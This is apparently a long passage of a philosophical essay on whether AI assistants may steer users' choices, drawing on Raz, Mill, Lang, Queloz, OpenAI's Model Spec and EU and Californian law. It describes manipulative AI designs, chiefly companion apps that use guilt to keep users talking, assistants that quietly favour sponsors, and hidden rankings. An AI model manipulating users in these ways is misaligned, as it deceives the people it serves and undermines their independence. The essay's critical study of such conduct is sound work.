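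On questions about how to live, a language model should give the main reasons on the other side even when people don't ask. This makes every answer longer and can give weak reasons the same standing as strong ones, but the model doesn't have to give both sides equal time. For example, "The class is free, but it lasts three hours and you said you were tired" is short and fair.

A limit on speed and length is harder to defend. Slowing the AI to human pace removed its advantage over the debaters, but people also felt they learned less from the slower version, and a debater's typing speed is not an especially respectful pace. It would be better to let people set the pace by having the assistant offer its two or three best reasons and give the others to anyone who wants them.

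An assistant should not argue about someone's way of life unless invited to, and should stop when the person says no. This is the limit that best answers Tsai. But the people who would gain most may never ask. If Leah's brother had spotted a real mistake about her pension, she would probably have wanted to know. An assistant could mention such a fact once, particularly if the stakes were high. It could also tell her once about a free drawing class nearby, but if she says she likes her evenings as they are, it should help her find a good film.

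## Governments, companies and users as sources of influence

Raz was writing about governments, but the provider that wants Leah to go to drawing classes is a company. His harm principle limits coercion, which providers can rarely use, but his independence condition also covers manipulation, whoever does it. The cellist's owner and the salesman who waited until his customer was tired were both private people. A provider could therefore fall outside the harm principle and still do the kind of wrong that led Raz to adopt it.

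### Whether the harm principle binds companies

The harm principle gives odd results if we apply it word for word to companies. It would let a provider coerce people whenever this prevented harm, although only public officials have the authority to do that outside emergencies. If we extended it to every kind of pressure, it would forbid much that seems innocent. For example, a chess club couldn't expel a member who refuses to play chess, and a publisher couldn't sell a Catholic assistant that urges its users to go to Mass, or a gardening assistant that discusses only gardening. Raz valued a variety of ways of life, and organisations that each promote one of them help maintain that variety.

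People who would give companies more freedom than governments usually argue that companies can't compel anyone. A citizen who dislikes a tax has to pay it, fight it in court or emigrate, while Leah can delete an app. Mark White, a critic of government nudges, says that a customer who tires of one coffee shop's manipulative promotions can try another. White adds that businesses are not paternalistic, since they want to make money from customers, not improve them. He also thinks people expect manipulation from businesses and guard against it, but expect better of government.

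These arguments are weaker for assistants. Customers leave over promotions they notice, but most people in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues thought the manipulative agents were helpful, so they would have had no reason to look for another. Leaving also helps only if a rival behaves better. Parmer's grocer was not paternalistic when he sold his customers worse snacks, but that hardly makes his trick more respectful than a health official's. The trick is less likely to work on customers who are on their guard, but it is still a trick. People are probably less guarded with an assistant than with an advertisement, because they have asked the assistant for advice.

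One reason to hold providers to something like Raz's standard is that there are so few of them. If a handful of companies answer most people's questions and all of them favour evening classes, switching from one to another won't help Leah much. Switching also gets harder with time, because after two years her assistant has information about her job, her friends and her bad back that a rival would lack. The prospect of losing this gives her a reason to put up with steering she dislikes, though it isn't coercion, because nobody has threatened her with the loss. Companies that depend on subscriptions or advertising also profit from keeping people talking, even when those people would rather stop.

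Mill's harm principle covers the pressure of public opinion as well as legal force, so he would not have thought it decisive that a provider has no police force. An assistant that scolded millions of people for the same harmless habit would exert that pressure more steadily than any neighbour could. He would have let an assistant recommend the class to Leah, but he would have been more likely to object if it shamed her every time she stayed at home.

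Philosophers in the republican tradition, who understand freedom as the absence of domination, would consider how much power a provider has as well as how it uses that power. *Republicanism and Perfectionism* (Lovett and Whitfield, 2013) describes domination as dependence on a relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power. Its examples are slaves, wives under traditional family law, citizens of tyrannies, and unprotected workers where jobs are scarce. Only the example of tyranny involves a government. The workers' example also shows why it matters whether people can leave, since an employer has much less power over someone who could quickly find another job.

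*Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to the algorithms behind advertising and social media, which can influence people without their awareness and which people have little power over. In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas also uses it to explain what is wrong with the uncontrolled power of online platforms.

This reasoning fits Raz's view of the willing slave. In a much milder way, Leah too depends on a provider that may never have manipulated her but could start at any time without her knowing. The comparison is limited because Leah, unlike the slave, can leave. But it suggests that dependence increases as leaving gets harder and as fewer outsiders can check what the provider is doing.

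The harm principle doesn't bind companies, but they still have a duty not to manipulate people, and they owe more care to people who depend on them more. The publisher of a Catholic assistant wrongs nobody if its customers know what they are buying and can easily stop using it. If the publisher made the only assistant a blind user could operate, it would have to be much more careful about urging that user to go to Mass.

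### Judging public and private influence

Moked challenged neutralists to show why the state's influence is worse than anyone else's. People who distrust companies face a similar challenge. Suppose a health ministry secretly has an assistant recommend salad, or a crisp company pays for the same place in the answer. Someone who objects to only one of these should explain why they don't mind the other.

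We should ask the same questions about influence from governments and companies, because manipulation depends on how an influence works and why somebody chose it. A silent ranking that relies on inertia does so whether a ministry or a company orders it. A weaker argument for treating the two alike is that the state's force also backs private influence, because the police protect whatever a company may lawfully do. This is Waldron's remark about guns, applied to business, and it is no more convincing here. A coffee shop's menu isn't coercive just because the police will evict a squatter from the shop.

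Supermarkets often sell shelf space at eye level to the highest bidder. If a government reserved some of that space for healthy food, it would be replacing one nudge with another, and it could state its reason publicly with less embarrassment than the supermarket could. Whether a public nudge is objectionable therefore depends partly on what it replaces. But this reasoning can excuse too much, because answering one manipulative nudge with another is only second best.

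Moked suggests that a judgment about how to live means more to citizens when it carries the state's authority, which companies lack, even if no penalty comes with it. He thinks such a judgment is usually most insulting when it concerns religion, less so when it concerns cultural pursuits, and perhaps not insulting at all on other matters. A Muslim user who tries the Catholic publisher's assistant out of curiosity can dismiss its suggestion to attend Mass on a Sunday morning. If the official government assistant makes the same suggestion, it implies that the country belongs more to some of its citizens than to others, because officials act in the name of all of them. A company doesn't speak for its users in this way, however many it has.

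This is a strong reason for governments to stay out of religion, but little reason for them to avoid recommending drawing classes, since hardly anyone would take that as a comment on their standing as a citizen.

The chance that people will feel insulted also doesn't mean a government should hide its part in the advice. Suppose a ministry secretly pays Leah's provider to favour evening classes. Nobody feels insulted because nobody knows, but Leah mistakes official policy for independent advice and cannot discount it. If the ministry recommended the classes openly, a few people might resent being told how to spend their evenings, but they could judge the advice knowing its source. They could also vote against the government, an option users don't have with a provider.

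### Consent to being steered

Suppose three people have assistants that suggest a drawing class before anything else at six o'clock every Tuesday, and ask once more if they say no. Leah asked for this because she wants to draw and knows she will make excuses. Omar accepted a setting called "Support my wellbeing" when he installed the app. Grace has never heard of any such setting.

Leah has lost very little independence, and she would have a complaint only if the assistant went beyond what she asked for. She agreed to a second reminder, but not to remarks about how lonely she will be at home, or to let anyone else steer her. If the provider takes money to list a college with a worse class first, her wish for encouragement to draw doesn't justify it.

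She also has to be able to stop. She could reasonably ask the assistant to wait ten minutes before it cancels the class, since the delay is short and she chose it. Telling it to ignore everything she says from then on would be different. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, compares this to selling oneself into slavery, which Mill thought self-defeating. Lang argues that nobody can coherently use a personal assistant to put themselves under a dictator, even if they sincerely believe the AI knows better.

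It isn't clear what Omar agreed to. He may have had sleep and exercise in mind. His consent covers only what he could have foreseen, so it would cover the Tuesday suggestions if the setting had read "Suggest evening classes before videos, and ask again if I say no". The more closely an assistant adapts to its user, the harder it is for anyone to predict what it will do. Lang recognises this problem and would have the assistant default to a cautious manner when users have no firm view about how much influence they want.

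How Omar came to accept the setting also matters. If the box was already ticked, the provider used one nudge to get his permission for others. If he had to accept to use the app, and every rival had the same condition, his agreement shows mainly that he needed an assistant. A general setting restores at most part of his independence, and it restores more if the assistant tells him when it is acting on the setting and lets him switch it off at that moment.

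Grace has not consented. The provider might say, perhaps correctly, that she would have agreed if asked, but the same was true of the cellist. That she would have agreed suggests the steering did her little damage, but it doesn't show that she was in charge of her Tuesdays. If the provider tells her now and she decides to keep the suggestions, she is in Leah's position from then on.

### Lang and Queloz on personal advisors

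The hardest cases arise when someone asks for help with a goal and then seems to abandon it. Lang's paper is about AI advisors that help people live better by their own standards, rather than those of Calvinism or utilitarianism. Such an advisor would keep one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to become, and give advice that brings the two closer.

Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian whose host has cooked meat. The advisor mentions the user's ideals, and the user replies that those are not their ideals. There are three possible explanations:

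- The advisor misunderstood what the user wanted.
- The user has really changed their mind.
- The user still has the ideals but is making excuses.

The advisor will stop people from growing if it always holds them to their earlier values, but it won't help them resist temptation if it accepts whatever they say at the moment. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who believed it was wrong to help Jim escape from slavery and did it anyway. An advisor that held Huck to his stated beliefs would have told him to hand Jim over.

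Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the user and the advisor both have to give reasons. The advisor can't veto or force a decision, but it can decline to update its picture of the user until it gets a good enough explanation, and it asks for a fuller one when a change is large and sudden. Some people might resent having to explain to software why they changed their minds. Lang replies that they need only show that their aims have changed, not defend the new ones.

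Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, replied that this neglects politics. He starts from what the political theorist Judith Shklar called the liberalism of fear, on which preventing the worst evils comes before achieving the greatest goods. The evil he has in mind is that someone could use these advisors to manipulate people who have much less power. He also worries that they would turn injustices into projects for self-improvement. An overworked nurse might ask for help with staying calm, for example, and get breathing exercises when what she needs is a union. He proposes three constraints:

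- Preventing domination takes priority.
- The public can contest the norms that advisors work by.
- Some civic burdens stay the same for everyone, whatever a user's personal goals.

In his reply, *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), Lang argues that a properly designed advisor would take in information only from its user, so outsiders could influence it only through its basic assumptions about logic, evidence and how people's values change. He suggests that makers may need to disclose some of these assumptions. His original paper also cited Koralus for the idea that many separate assistants are less dangerous than one central system of nudges.

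Queloz and Lang also disagree about memory. Queloz imagines an advisor telling its user that they felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, which would be hard to argue with. Lang agrees but thinks it should be hard to argue with, because we would expect the user to take it seriously if thirty friends and relatives remembered the same thing, or if the user's diary recorded it.

The comparison with a diary is fair if users can read the whole record. Otherwise they have to trust the advisor not to leave out past occasions when they felt the way they do now. Thirty friends also notice different things and don't all work for the same company. For the same reason, a million personal advisors give little protection against central control if one provider can change them all with one update.

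Lang concedes that getting companies or governments to follow his design, and checking whether they have, is a separate and tricky matter. He thereby grants most of Queloz's objection, which was about who controls the advisors, not how a faithful one would behave. Lang also accepts that preventing domination comes first and that the public should be able to contest the norms, though he has doubts about how much democratic control Queloz wants. He rejects only building civic beliefs into the advisor, since an advisor that pushed them would no longer be personal.

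### OpenAI's rules for its models

Providers have already answered some of these questions in their own rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, commits the company not to let anyone use them for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI says that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

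Several of the detailed rules are stricter than anything in Raz, who would have objected to a manipulative sales pitch but not to an honest one. OpenAI's models may not pursue revenue for the company as a goal of their own. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the right answer is that the free plan may well be enough. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that OpenAI intends to optimise answers to benefit users, not to keep them on the site when that does them no good.

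OpenAI is also more cautious than Raz about promoting the good. The company aims to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that aim on their own initiative, partly because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is close to state neutrality applied to a company. If someone asks for help with a tobacco firm's business plan, for instance, the model should write the plan without lecturing. Raz might have objected, as he did to neutral governments, that the good is worth promoting. The company could reply that its users came for help and did not ask it to improve them.

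OpenAI's guidance is still slightly perfectionist. Where instructions are ambiguous, a model should assume that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness and truth. It may also push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, as long as it respects their final decision. Leah's assistant could therefore mention the class when she asks vaguely what to do, but should find her a film if that is what she wants. It could not go beyond the limits they had agreed and book the class for her own good, because OpenAI allows no exception for actions that seem to be in the user's best interest. Raz and OpenAI largely agree on all this.

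They come apart over the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI calls developers.

| What the assistant does | Under OpenAI's rules | On Raz's view |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes an OpenAI plan the user doesn't need | Forbidden | Wrong if the pitch is manipulative |
| Makes it its own mission to improve users' lives | Forbidden | Allowed, if it only encourages them |
| Steers a shop's customers towards the shop's own goods | Allowed if the shop asks | Allowed if customers know whose assistant it is |
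| Gives one-sided advice on a developer's unseen instructions | Allowed within limits | Wrong if users expect balanced advice |

The last row follows from how OpenAI's rules fit together. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can change, and OpenAI argues that this keeps the change visible. It is visible to users when they give the instruction themselves, but developers can give it too, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about developers' instructions and may have different goals from developers. The ban on manipulation still applies, so users' protection depends heavily on how broadly OpenAI interprets it. The company has promised not to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, like ChatGPT, but it only encourages developers to follow the principles it sets for those products.

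OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors. This is White's argument about the coffee shop, and it has the same weakness. Users notice when an assistant refuses to answer questions, so competition discourages that much more than it discourages quietly favouring a sponsor.

OpenAI can also change the rules, and it admits that its models don't yet fully follow them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and making models clearer about their own limits. None of these changes weakens the protection against steering. But users would have no vote on a later update that did, and they would have to read the new rules to find out about it.

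## When the law may forbid manipulative AI design

A law against manipulative assistants coerces Leah's provider, which would face fines for breaking it, but not Leah. Raz's harm principle therefore applies to the law, and anyone who supports the law has to show that manipulating Leah harms her. This is easy to show if the assistant talks her out of her savings, but harder if it tricks her into a drawing class that she ends up loving.

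### From independence to a ban

Since Raz understood harm as a loss of autonomy, his followers can argue for a ban in six steps:

1. People live autonomously only if they have independence, and manipulation violates independence.
2. Independence matters enough to give others, including companies, a duty not to manipulate people.
3. Anyone who breaks this duty leaves people worse off than they should be, which is harm in Raz's sense even if they lose no money, time or options.
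4. A provider that manipulates its users therefore harms them.
5. Government may use coercion to prevent harm, so it may forbid the provider to manipulate its users.
6. The ban must be proportionate, so it must protect more autonomy than it takes away.

A follower of Mill would reject step 3 in the case of the drawing class. They might agree that the provider treated Leah badly, but she had a good evening, so they would see no harm for the law to prevent. A follower of Feinberg would probably reject it too, because Feinberg required both a violation of rights and a setback to interests, and Leah has suffered only the first. They could argue instead that the manipulation set back her interest in running her own life, but every manipulation does that, so this argument would bring Feinberg very close to Raz.

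Step 3 is also difficult for Raz, because harm in his sense concerns a person's prospects. Someone whom an assistant tricks into ordering a salad has the same opportunities the next day. It is more convincing to say that steering becomes harmful when there is enough of it to affect how someone's life goes than to insist, as a follower of Raz could, that any loss of independence, however small, is a loss of autonomy. The case for regulating an assistant that people consult every day is therefore much stronger than the case for regulating Parmer's grocer.

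Followers of Mill can still support a broad ban because, on one reading of Mill, the state may forbid harmless conduct if doing so prevents harm. Regulators can't easily tell which users a manipulative design has helped, and a company that learns to manipulate people for their own good may later do it for money. Forbidding all such designs might therefore prevent more harm than forbidding only the harmful ones, much as Edwards argued about trespass. But this argument needs evidence that the broader ban would prevent more harm.

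Legal coercion is usually easier to justify as proportionate when it targets a company rather than an individual. A fine does not separate anyone from their children, as prison can, and the engineers remain free to build an honest assistant. The publisher of a Catholic assistant has a stronger complaint, because a badly drafted ban could stop it from expressing its beliefs.

### When personalisation leaves people worse off

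In *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) defend an account of harm that Mill's followers would find easier to accept. They argue that algorithms benefit consumers largely by personalising what they offer, but that personalisation also harms people who lack information or have behavioural biases.

Suppose a shop sells a food supplement for £12. It is worth £10 to Ann, but she overestimates its benefits and would pay up to £20. She buys it and is £2 worse off. It is also worth £10 to Ben, who knows this and doesn't buy it. If an algorithm sets a separate price for each customer, it might charge Ann £19 and Ben £9. Ann is now £9 worse off, while Ben buys the supplement and is £1 better off. Forbidding personalised prices would protect Ann from the higher price, but Ben would lose his £1 gain.

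The test on this account is whether people end up worse off, so it gives no reason to object to Leah's happy evening. It also covers some harm without manipulation. The algorithm need not influence Ann's judgment, because it can charge her more for a mistake she has already made.

### The harm condition in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and its ban on manipulation is closer to Mill than to Raz. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a practice must meet four conditions before the ban applies. Under *Article 5*, paragraph 1(a), these are roughly as follows:

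1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

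Paragraph 1(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm.

Lawmakers were clearly concerned about autonomy. In the recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they describe manipulative techniques as ones that "subvert or impair" a person's autonomy, decision-making or free choice. But they did not treat this as enough for a ban, which also requires harm to something like a person's health or finances.

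The European Commission issued guidelines on these bans in 2025. They are not legally binding, a Commission official told BusinessWorld (*EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*). According to DLA Piper (2025), the guidelines in principle exempt systems that are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm. They also protect "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to feelings as well as reason but must explain the system's objectives and how it works.

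The guidelines might permit manipulation meant to benefit the user. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads them as banning subliminal influence only if the provider or the business using the system intends significant harm. That requirement of intent is hard to reconcile with the Act, which also covers unintended harmful effects. But the conclusion is largely right, because influence that really benefits people is unlikely to cause significant harm. A provider that secretly influenced users in ways that benefited them would not break the ban, even though its methods would fall short of lawful persuasion.

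### Laws that require no further harm

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law already in force, bars online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A platform can breach it even if users lose nothing else. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the article excludes practices covered by EU consumer law on unfair practices or by data protection law. The article also applies only to online platforms, which the Digital Services Act defines as services that store information for users and spread it to the public, so it may not cover an assistant that answers Leah in private.

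Two other articles of the Act regulate recommendations without forbidding steering. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main criteria behind their recommendations and explain any options for changing those criteria. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one way of getting recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user.

The Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. Its Article 10 would forbid businesses to design their online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Act would ban ten tricks in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover in some cases. The European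 Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal.

California passed Senate Bill 243, a law on companion chatbots, in 2025. Operators must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals.

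| Law | Status | Must there be harm beyond the manipulation? | Beneficial steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | In force | Yes, significant harm | Allowed if significant harm is unlikely |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force | No | No exception for good aims |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38 | In force | No | Allowed, with disclosure and, on the largest services, an option without profiling |
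| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed | No | No exception in the general ban |
| California, Senate Bill 243 | In force | Not for the duties, though private lawsuits require an injury | Not addressed |

The Digital Services Act and the proposed Digital Fairness Act are therefore closer to Raz, while the AI Act adds a condition that a follower of Mill would want. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* for a strong version of the proposed law because, they say, manipulative designs systematically undermine users' autonomy as well as their well-being.

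### A companion app that uses guilt

Suppose a companion app replies to every goodbye by saying how lonely it will be, and users stay to comfort it. This is probably a manipulative technique under the AI Act, but the significant harm required for a ban is much harder to prove. In the experiments on farewells, people sent a few extra messages, which took only a little time. If someone stays up talking every night for months, loses sleep and stops seeing friends, the ban might apply. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* notes that regulators would have to assess addictive designs case by case.

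Wiggin reports that the guidelines mention mental health chatbots that might exploit vulnerable users, but only where serious harm is likely. Paragraph 1(b) does not list loneliness as a vulnerability, though a user's age or social situation might be relevant.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would make such cases easier to prove. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, explain that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision, so a regulator could act before the app sold anything. Vulnerability could also depend on a person's circumstances, not only on categories such as age. It is less clear whether an emotional reply counts as part of an interface's design.

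Article 17 of the proposal covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including certain AI interactions. *EU priprema zakon protiv zavisnosti od društvenih mreža i AI četbotova* (2026), a Serbian news summary of Bloomberg's reporting on a draft, says these include simulating personal relationships to keep people chatting. The main remedy is to let users turn the features off. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that this leaves users to protect themselves. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it could disrupt business models. In its consultation, 58 per cent of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off unless users turned them on.

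An off switch for the companion's sadness is a poor remedy for guilt, because a user who feels responsible for its happiness might feel cruel for using the switch. On Raz's view, the law could reasonably forbid guilt-inducing farewells, at least if the app uses them regularly. People who enjoy talking to the companion could still do so, and the company would lose only the profit it makes from people who want to leave. But a ban on guilt alone would still let the companion claim to have one more thing to say. It would be better to forbid replies designed to keep users talking after they have said goodbye, with an exception for real emergencies.

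The Commission has proposed stricter rules for minors in a separate law, the EU KIDS Act. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers of chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". A child can find comfort in a chatbot without depending on it, but if the bot acts upset when the child leaves, Roeingh places it in the grey area where reliance begins. Raz could accept more protection for children because they are still developing the abilities that autonomy requires.

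### An assistant that ranks healthier meals first

Suppose Leah asks an assistant what to order for dinner, and it lists the healthiest meals first without telling her. The AI Act would almost certainly allow this, even if a court counted the ranking as a deceptive technique, because it causes no significant harm. The answer could change if the assistant kept pushing low-calorie meals on someone recovering from an eating disorder. Advice that helps other users might seriously harm that person, which is a good reason to be cautious about ranking food by a single idea of health.

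If a food-delivery platform made the ranking, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act would require the platform to state the ranking's main criteria. Leah could then find out that health was one of them, but she would have to read the terms and conditions. Article 25 might apply if the platform presented the order as based on price or customer ratings. If the platform merely listed lentils above burgers, it would be hard to argue that this had impaired Leah's decision, especially since being listed first in a chat had so little effect on which books readers chose. Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would raise much the same question for an assistant that is not part of a platform.

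On Raz's view, the ranking wrongs Leah if it gives her a false impression, for instance because she asked for the cheapest meals and the list puts the healthiest first. A follower of Mill would see little reason for the law to intervene unless the false impression costs her money or harms her in some other way. A follower of Raz could support a legal duty to say "healthiest first" at the top of the list, because this would protect her independence while barely burdening the provider. Banning the ranking would be disproportionate, since some meal has to come first and many people would be glad of the help.

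### Whether a ban would reach too far

If government may forbid whatever distorts people's decisions, it must judge which influences do, and it could abuse that power. A charity's photograph of a hungry child plays on people's feelings, and so does a sermon about hell. An official who disliked the charity or the church could call either manipulative. Raz's broad idea of harm makes this worry more serious because the official would not have to show that anyone had lost money or become ill.

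ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, objects similarly to the EU proposal. It argues that the term "addictive design" confuses addiction with engagement, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a law about "excessive" use could apply to books and television. This is a strong objection to a test based on how long people use something, because a novel can keep someone awake until three in the morning without manipulating them.

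This objection is weaker against a law that protects independence, because lawmakers can justify such a law without showing that anyone is addicted. They need evidence that a feature makes people carry on against their own wishes without giving them a good reason to. The experiments on farewells provide some evidence of this. Lawmakers should look for similar evidence about autoplay or streaks before restricting them, and should not treat long use as proof.

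The law can also limit the danger to speech by forbidding methods regardless of what they promote. A ban on fake notifications applies equally to a charity, a church and a casino, and none of them needs such notifications to make its case. Openly presented arguments should stay legal even when they are one-sided or emotional, because people can answer them and the state is a poor judge of which side is right. If an assistant hides whose interests it serves, requiring disclosure would usually be enough.

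A list of forbidden tricks gives companies clearer guidance than a general ban does, but the Commission could add to the proposed list without a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power because companies invent new tricks, and they would extend it to offline practices. Using it to ban false countdown timers seems reasonable, but only elected legislators should decide whether to restrict a kind of argument.

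Large technology companies object that existing EU law already deals with these harms. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* grants that this is partly true, since Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids some manipulative interfaces. But Article 25 may not cover private assistants, and the AI Act applies only where significant harm is likely. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their own designs. However, DSA Observatory (2026) finds that in three rounds of reports the platforms largely avoided examining designs that maximise engagement, and concentrated on users who misbehave.

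The proposed KIDS Act would restrict chatbots' use of what minors told them in earlier conversations, because a chatbot that remembers a child's troubles can seem like a friend who knows them. But Roeingh points out that a chatbot that forgot yesterday's mention of suicide could miss a serious danger today, so the proposal makes an exception for safety.

### Whether government may require assistants to promote the good

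If government may forbid a provider from manipulating Leah, it might also want to require the provider to encourage her to live better. A law requiring providers to offer one of Sunstein's Choice Engines would be mild if users could ignore the engine, but one requiring every assistant to rank evening classes above videos would interfere much more.

Either law would coerce the provider, so on Raz's view it is justified only if it prevents harm. Suppose people with serious debts often don't know that free advice exists, and may lose their homes without it. A law could then reasonably require assistants to mention the advice when someone asks for help with debt. A law requiring assistants to recommend drawing would be much harder to justify in a town that already has plenty to do. Leah might gain from the recommendation, but the provider has no duty to supply it, just as residents with enough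 good options have no duty to pay for a second concert hall.

The user also has a complaint, because Leah cannot escape a preference that the law imposes on every company. If only one company favoured evening classes, she could try another. Labelling the suggestion "recommended by the Department of Health" would avoid misleading her about its source, but it would not show that the government was entitled to make companies carry it.

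Governments can promote good pursuits without such a requirement. They can fund free classes, publish reliable information that assistants may use, or offer a public assistant that openly recommends the classes. Taxes would usually fund these measures, so the taxpayer's complaint would remain, but providers could still disagree with the recommendations. That freedom is valuable because officials may be wrong about what is good for people. Sunstein (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also warns that Choice Engines might have their own biases. If the law required every assistant to use the same engine, people would have no independent adviser to help them notice its mistakes.
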